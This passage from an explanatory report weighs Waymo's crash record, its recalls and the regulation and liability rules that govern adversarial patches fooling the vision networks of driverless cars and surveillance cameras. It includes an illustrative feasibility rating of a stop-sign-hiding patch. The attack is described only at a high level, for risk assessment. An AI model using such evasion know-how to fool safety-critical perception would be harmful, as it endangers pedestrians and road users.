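Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate was 68 per cent lower, with a margin of error from 60 to 75. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure, although the researchers did not correct for unreported human crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often.

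The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were subjective and that the result doesn't apply to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its mileage. About half of the Waymo cars that crashed were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues therefore warn that crashing less often than humans does not make a driverless car "safe".

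There is too little data to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a one-in-three chance of having none. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, says a billion miles are needed. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* quotes him and reports that Waymo has withdrawn a claim that it was already reducing fatalities. Koopman also notes that most of the miles were driven in places with good driving conditions.

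The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. A report by a group called Impact NYC found that Waymo had a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Miller, who quotes the report in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the finding. Waymo considers a comparison with professional drivers worthwhile but says that no public data allow one across a wide range of crashes.

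### One fault in thousands of cars

Recent investigations have found faults that barely show up in crash statistics. In December 2025, Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Such recalls usually mean a software update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that on 9 November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that another federal agency, the National Transportation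 Safety Board, is also investigating.

InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* describes an earlier 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway lanes closed for construction. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that 13 incidents led to the recall, and five of the events Waymo reviewed happened on a single day in April.

In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. It then issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One again concerned closed lanes, and the other police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the closed-lane incidents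 caused no collisions or injuries.

None of this involved an attacker, and it doesn't refute the crash comparisons, which exclude freeways. But it shows that thousands of cars with the same software can repeat the same mistake, whereas if one human driver misunderstands a closed lane, the next may still get it right. The school-bus inquiry also suggests that a manufacturer might not be able to end an attack on its whole fleet with one software update, since the first update may not have been enough to fix even an ordinary fault that the company knew about.

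### What the record leaves out

A crash record combines two risks. If q is the share of miles driven under attack, r₀ the crash rate in ordinary traffic and r₁ the rate under attack, the overall rate is

r = (1 − q) · r₀ + q · r₁

As long as q is close to zero, r is practically the same as r₀, so the record provides almost no information about r₁. Another 200 million miles without an attack would not change that.

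An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen one at a time or all at once. Suppose each of 4,488 cars has a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous failure each day. If the failures are independent, the fleet has one about every two days, and engineers soon learn what goes wrong. If all the cars instead fail on the same day, once in 10,000 days, the average is the same, but the fleet will probably run for years without a failure. A published pattern that could fool every car would resemble the second case, although it would affect only cars that passed a copy of it.

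By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided about 55 serious crashes in 271 million miles. Attacks that fool the cars' networks would have had to cause about 55 serious crashes over the same distance to cancel that benefit. No successful attack of this kind on a driverless taxi is publicly known, so on the evidence so far, the comparison clearly favours deployment.

Whether such a comparison is enough is both a moral and a statistical question. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road-safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the opposite view, that a drug company can't avoid the rules for testing a cancer drug by arguing that patients would have died of cancer anyway. Schneier finds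 both arguments compelling. The second is especially strong for attacks, because a patched sign may endanger a pedestrian who never agreed to take part in the trial.

Before Waymo releases new software, it decides whether its cars are safe enough by using a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It doesn't base this decision on the crash comparison, but uses crash data as a check afterwards. A safety case can cover attacks that have never happened, but only if the company includes them.

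### Do surveillance cameras prevent crime?

No comparable record exists for surveillance, and the best evidence concerns cameras in general. In 2019, the criminologists Piza, Welsh, Farrington and Thomas reviewed 40 years of evaluations and found that crime fell by about 13 per cent in areas with cameras, relative to similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and they found no effect on violent crime. Schemes in which staff actively watched the pictures reduced crime more than those that only recorded.

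Vendors could cite that last result, since a network can watch every camera at once. But most of the schemes had no deep network, so the review can't show what adding one would do. It might prevent more burglaries or only save staff time.

The evidence on face recognition is more direct but still limited. In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police uses on live video. At one common setting, the system recognised 89 per cent of the people on the watch list who walked past and wrongly matched about one in 6,000 others. The test didn't measure whether crime fell. A 2024 study of 268 US cities by Johnson and others found that serious violence was lower where police used face recognition. But cities that buy such systems may change their policing in other ways at the same time, and statistical corrections can only partly account for that.

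None of these studies measured how well a system performs against people who try to evade it. The fourth premise in the argument for deployment, that the benefit exceeds the expected loss, therefore has much weaker support for surveillance than for driverless taxis. Both the benefit and the expected loss are uncertain, because an alarm log doesn't record the intruders the system missed.

### Rating a patched stop sign

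Car makers have a formal method for rating attacks in ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard on cybersecurity in road vehicles. Engineers first list what an attacker might damage and how. They then rate the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe, and the feasibility of the attack as very low, low, medium or high. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5.

One way to rate feasibility is to add up points for what the attack demands. More points mean a more difficult attack. An annex to the standard gives these values as an example:

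| What the attack demands | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

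A total of 13 points or fewer means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's sample matrix, a severe impact has a risk value of 5 at high feasibility, 4 at medium, 3 at low and 2 at very low.

The following ratings of a patch that hides a stop sign are illustrative and don't come from any manufacturer. A car that misses a stop sign can kill somebody, so the impact is severe. Suppose the attack takes a month to prepare (4 points), the attacker needs restricted information about the car's detector (3), and the sign is easy to reach (1). These add up to 8 points. The table below adds the points for different levels of expertise and equipment, and each cell gives the total and the resulting risk value.

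| Expertise | Standard equipment | Specialised equipment | Bespoke equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layman | 8 points, risk 5 | 12 points, risk 5 | 15 points, risk 4 |
| Proficient | 11 points, risk 5 | 15 points, risk 4 | 18 points, risk 4 |
| Expert | 14 points, risk 4 | 18 points, risk 4 | 21 points, risk 3 |
| Several experts | 16 points, risk 4 | 20 points, risk 3 | 23 points, risk 3 |

The risk value of the same sticker on the same sign depends on the attacker an engineer assumes. It is the highest possible for a proficient hobbyist with a computer and a colour printer, but only 3 for several experts with a purpose-built test rig. Both assumptions can be defended. Published attack software may let a proficient programmer compute a pattern, but the poor results of older hiding attacks on production cars suggest that making a reliable one takes much more.

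Time matters even more than expertise or equipment. If an expert with standard equipment needs six months instead of one, the total rises from 14 to 27 points and the risk value falls to 2, nearly the lowest. Once somebody publishes a working pattern, a layman can print it in a day without inside knowledge. The total is then 1 point and the risk value is 5, the highest, although the car has not changed.

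The example scales have two weaknesses for this kind of attack. They have no separate entry for the chance of success, so if a pattern works on only one car in ten, an engineer has to account for that by assuming the attacker needs more time or better equipment. The safety scale also measures only how badly a person could be hurt, so a patch that endangers one car and a pattern that endangers every car of a model can both count as severe.

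After the rating, the company decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example with an insurer) or retain it. The standard doesn't set a risk value above which a company must act, but a company that retains a risk has to record its reasons and keep checking whether they still hold. The record makes it possible to tell whether a company accepted a risk or overlooked it, which surveys of practitioners could seldom establish.

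### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation 155 makes such a risk assessment compulsory in countries that apply it. In the European Union, it has covered all new vehicles since July 2024. A manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity throughout the company, assess and address the risks to each type of vehicle, and report the attacks it observes to the authorities at least once a year.

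This regulation does not mention patches on road signs, and it is unclear whether it covers them. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and somebody who sticks a patch on a sign touches no component of the car. However, an annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects. Its example is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox, and a patch arguably does the same to a camera. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so a careful reading would include patches.

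Gao is more critical in *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Gao argues that existing rules focus on the vehicle and its components and neglect threats in the surroundings. The definition's wording supports this, although the magnet example and the catch-all clause allow a regulator to demand more.

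Another standard, ISO 21448, covers failures that occur although nothing is broken, such as a camera missing a sign in low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such failures and test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore applies if ordinary graffiti hides a stop sign from the network, but not if somebody computed the same pattern on purpose. That case falls under ISO/SAE 21434, provided the company regards patches as a cyber threat at all. If separate teams handle the two standards, each could leave the patch to the other.

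ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on artificial intelligence in vehicles. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by design errors, random hardware faults and inadequate outputs from an AI component. Missing a stop sign is an inadequate output even when a patch causes it, so a developer can use the guidance to test robustness. However, the guidance is voluntary, and its scope statement does not mention attackers.

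Rules specific to automated driving mostly refer back to Regulation 155. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system and accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as proof. Any uncertainty about how Regulation 155 treats patches therefore also applies to Regulation 157. A more general UN regulation on automated driving, drafted for adoption in 2026, relies on safety cases and audits of how each company manages safety.

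Aviation has moved more cautiously. Valentin describes the European aviation regulator's 2020 plan to approve pilot-assistance AI by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights only by 2035.

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal standards, with no approval procedure like Europe's. NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, even if the defect has hurt nobody. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet. An adversarial patch that reliably fooled a widely sold car could lead to a recall in the same way, although NHTSA would first have to decide that a network's response to a doctored sign is a defect in the car.

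California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let police cite a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also order the company to direct its fleet out of an area within two minutes. Such an order wouldn't protect the first car to pass a doctored sign, but it could protect the rest of the fleet if somebody recognised the attack.

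### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is the clearest legal text on the subject. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient against attack. Their measures must cover, "where appropriate", several attacks specific to AI, including adversarial examples, or model evasion, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article sets no minimum success rate for these defences, and the words "where appropriate" allow providers to argue that a particular system doesn't need them.

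Article 15 of the EU AI Act affects cars only indirectly. Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle type approval, from most of the Act. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those vehicle laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Until it does, car makers have no direct duty under Article 15.

An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric surveillance, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The table shows what this means for the systems discussed so far.

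| System | Duties under Article 15 |
|---|---|
| Face recognition that looks for people in a crowd | From 2 December 2027 |
| Software that infers emotions or sensitive traits from faces | From 2 December 2027, where the Act permits it |
| Face check that only confirms a claimed identity at a door | None under the biometric heading |
| Intruder alarm that only detects whether a person is present | Generally none |
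| Self-driving car | None directly, only through future vehicle rules |

The duties generally apply to systems on the market before the starting date only if their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline, so a police force could run an older face recognition system for some time without having to show how it resists a printed patch.

The Act also requires two competent people to each confirm a match from such a face recognition system before anybody acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for the police where they consider it disproportionate. The rule helps someone the system has wrongly matched, but it does not help identify someone whose disguise prevents a match.

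The law therefore covers surveillance systems whose mistakes can threaten people's rights by getting an innocent person arrested. It mostly doesn't cover ordinary intruder alarms, even though intruders have the clearest motive to wear a pattern that fools the detector.

### Who pays when an attack succeeds

An attacker who causes a crash is liable for it, but may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so somebody else usually bears the loss. In the European Union, a new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. In deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer's liability to the victim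 is not reduced. So if a court regards a car's vulnerability as a defect that contributed to a crash, the manufacturer is liable even though someone else put up the sticker that fooled the car.

This condition is the difficult part. The manufacturer may argue that no car could have recognised the sign with the knowledge available at the time, and the weak record of existing defences against such attacks would support that argument. The victim would point to other cars that stopped.

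In the United States, liability depends largely on state law. A deliberate crime by a third party can relieve a company of responsibility, but usually not if the company should have foreseen it. Each published attack makes that defence harder to sustain. Courts sometimes express the duty of care as a comparison, named after the judge Learned Hand, in which a company is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. A precaution that costs 2 million dollars would be required if it prevented a 1 per cent chance of a loss of 500 million, but not if the chance were 0.1 per cent. As with the cost of hardening, the answer depends on a frequency of attacks that nobody has measured.

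The share of the loss that falls on the party able to prevent it varies widely. A driverless taxi company has few others to blame, because it often runs the software, owns the cars and employs the remote staff, and its passengers can't influence the driving. But in a level 2 car, the driver must supervise the system, and the manufacturer can argue that an attentive person would have seen the stop sign. Part of the loss then shifts to the driver and the driver's insurer, so the manufacturer has less reason to pay for a defence against such attacks.

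Compensation may not be the largest cost for a taxi company. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes damaged public confidence and ended the programmes of Uber and Cruise. In the Cruise crash, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the taxi's path, and the taxi then dragged her. Cruise lost its business even though another driver had started the crash, so a taxi company can't assume that the public would forgive a crash started by an attacker.

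The vendor of a surveillance camera has much less to lose. If a burglar in a patterned shirt gets past an alarm, the owner of the goods or an insurer bears the loss, and the vendor's contract will often limit its liability. The owner may never learn why the alarm didn't go off. Suppose a defence would cost a vendor 1 million euros and save its customers 3 million in thefts. A vendor that bore the whole loss would buy the defence, but one that bore a fifth of it would not, because it would save only 600,000 euros. Customers could pay extra for a camera that resists attacks, but they would need a way to identify one.

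When a system misidentifies someone, that person bears the loss first and has to seek compensation afterwards. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face recognition match, which no attacker had caused. In 2024, more than four years after the arrest, the city settled his lawsuit, paid him 300,000 dollars and agreed not to arrest people on the basis of such a match alone. If an attacker had caused the match, Williams would have had the additional difficulty of proving it.

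Liability also gives a company reason to keep its risk ratings up to date. In a lawsuit, the victim's lawyers can often demand the file in which engineers judged that a patch attack would take several experts and accepted the risk. The file may help the company's defence if that assumption was reasonable and the company kept checking it, but it would be evidence of negligence if someone had since published a pattern that anyone could print and nobody had revised the rating.
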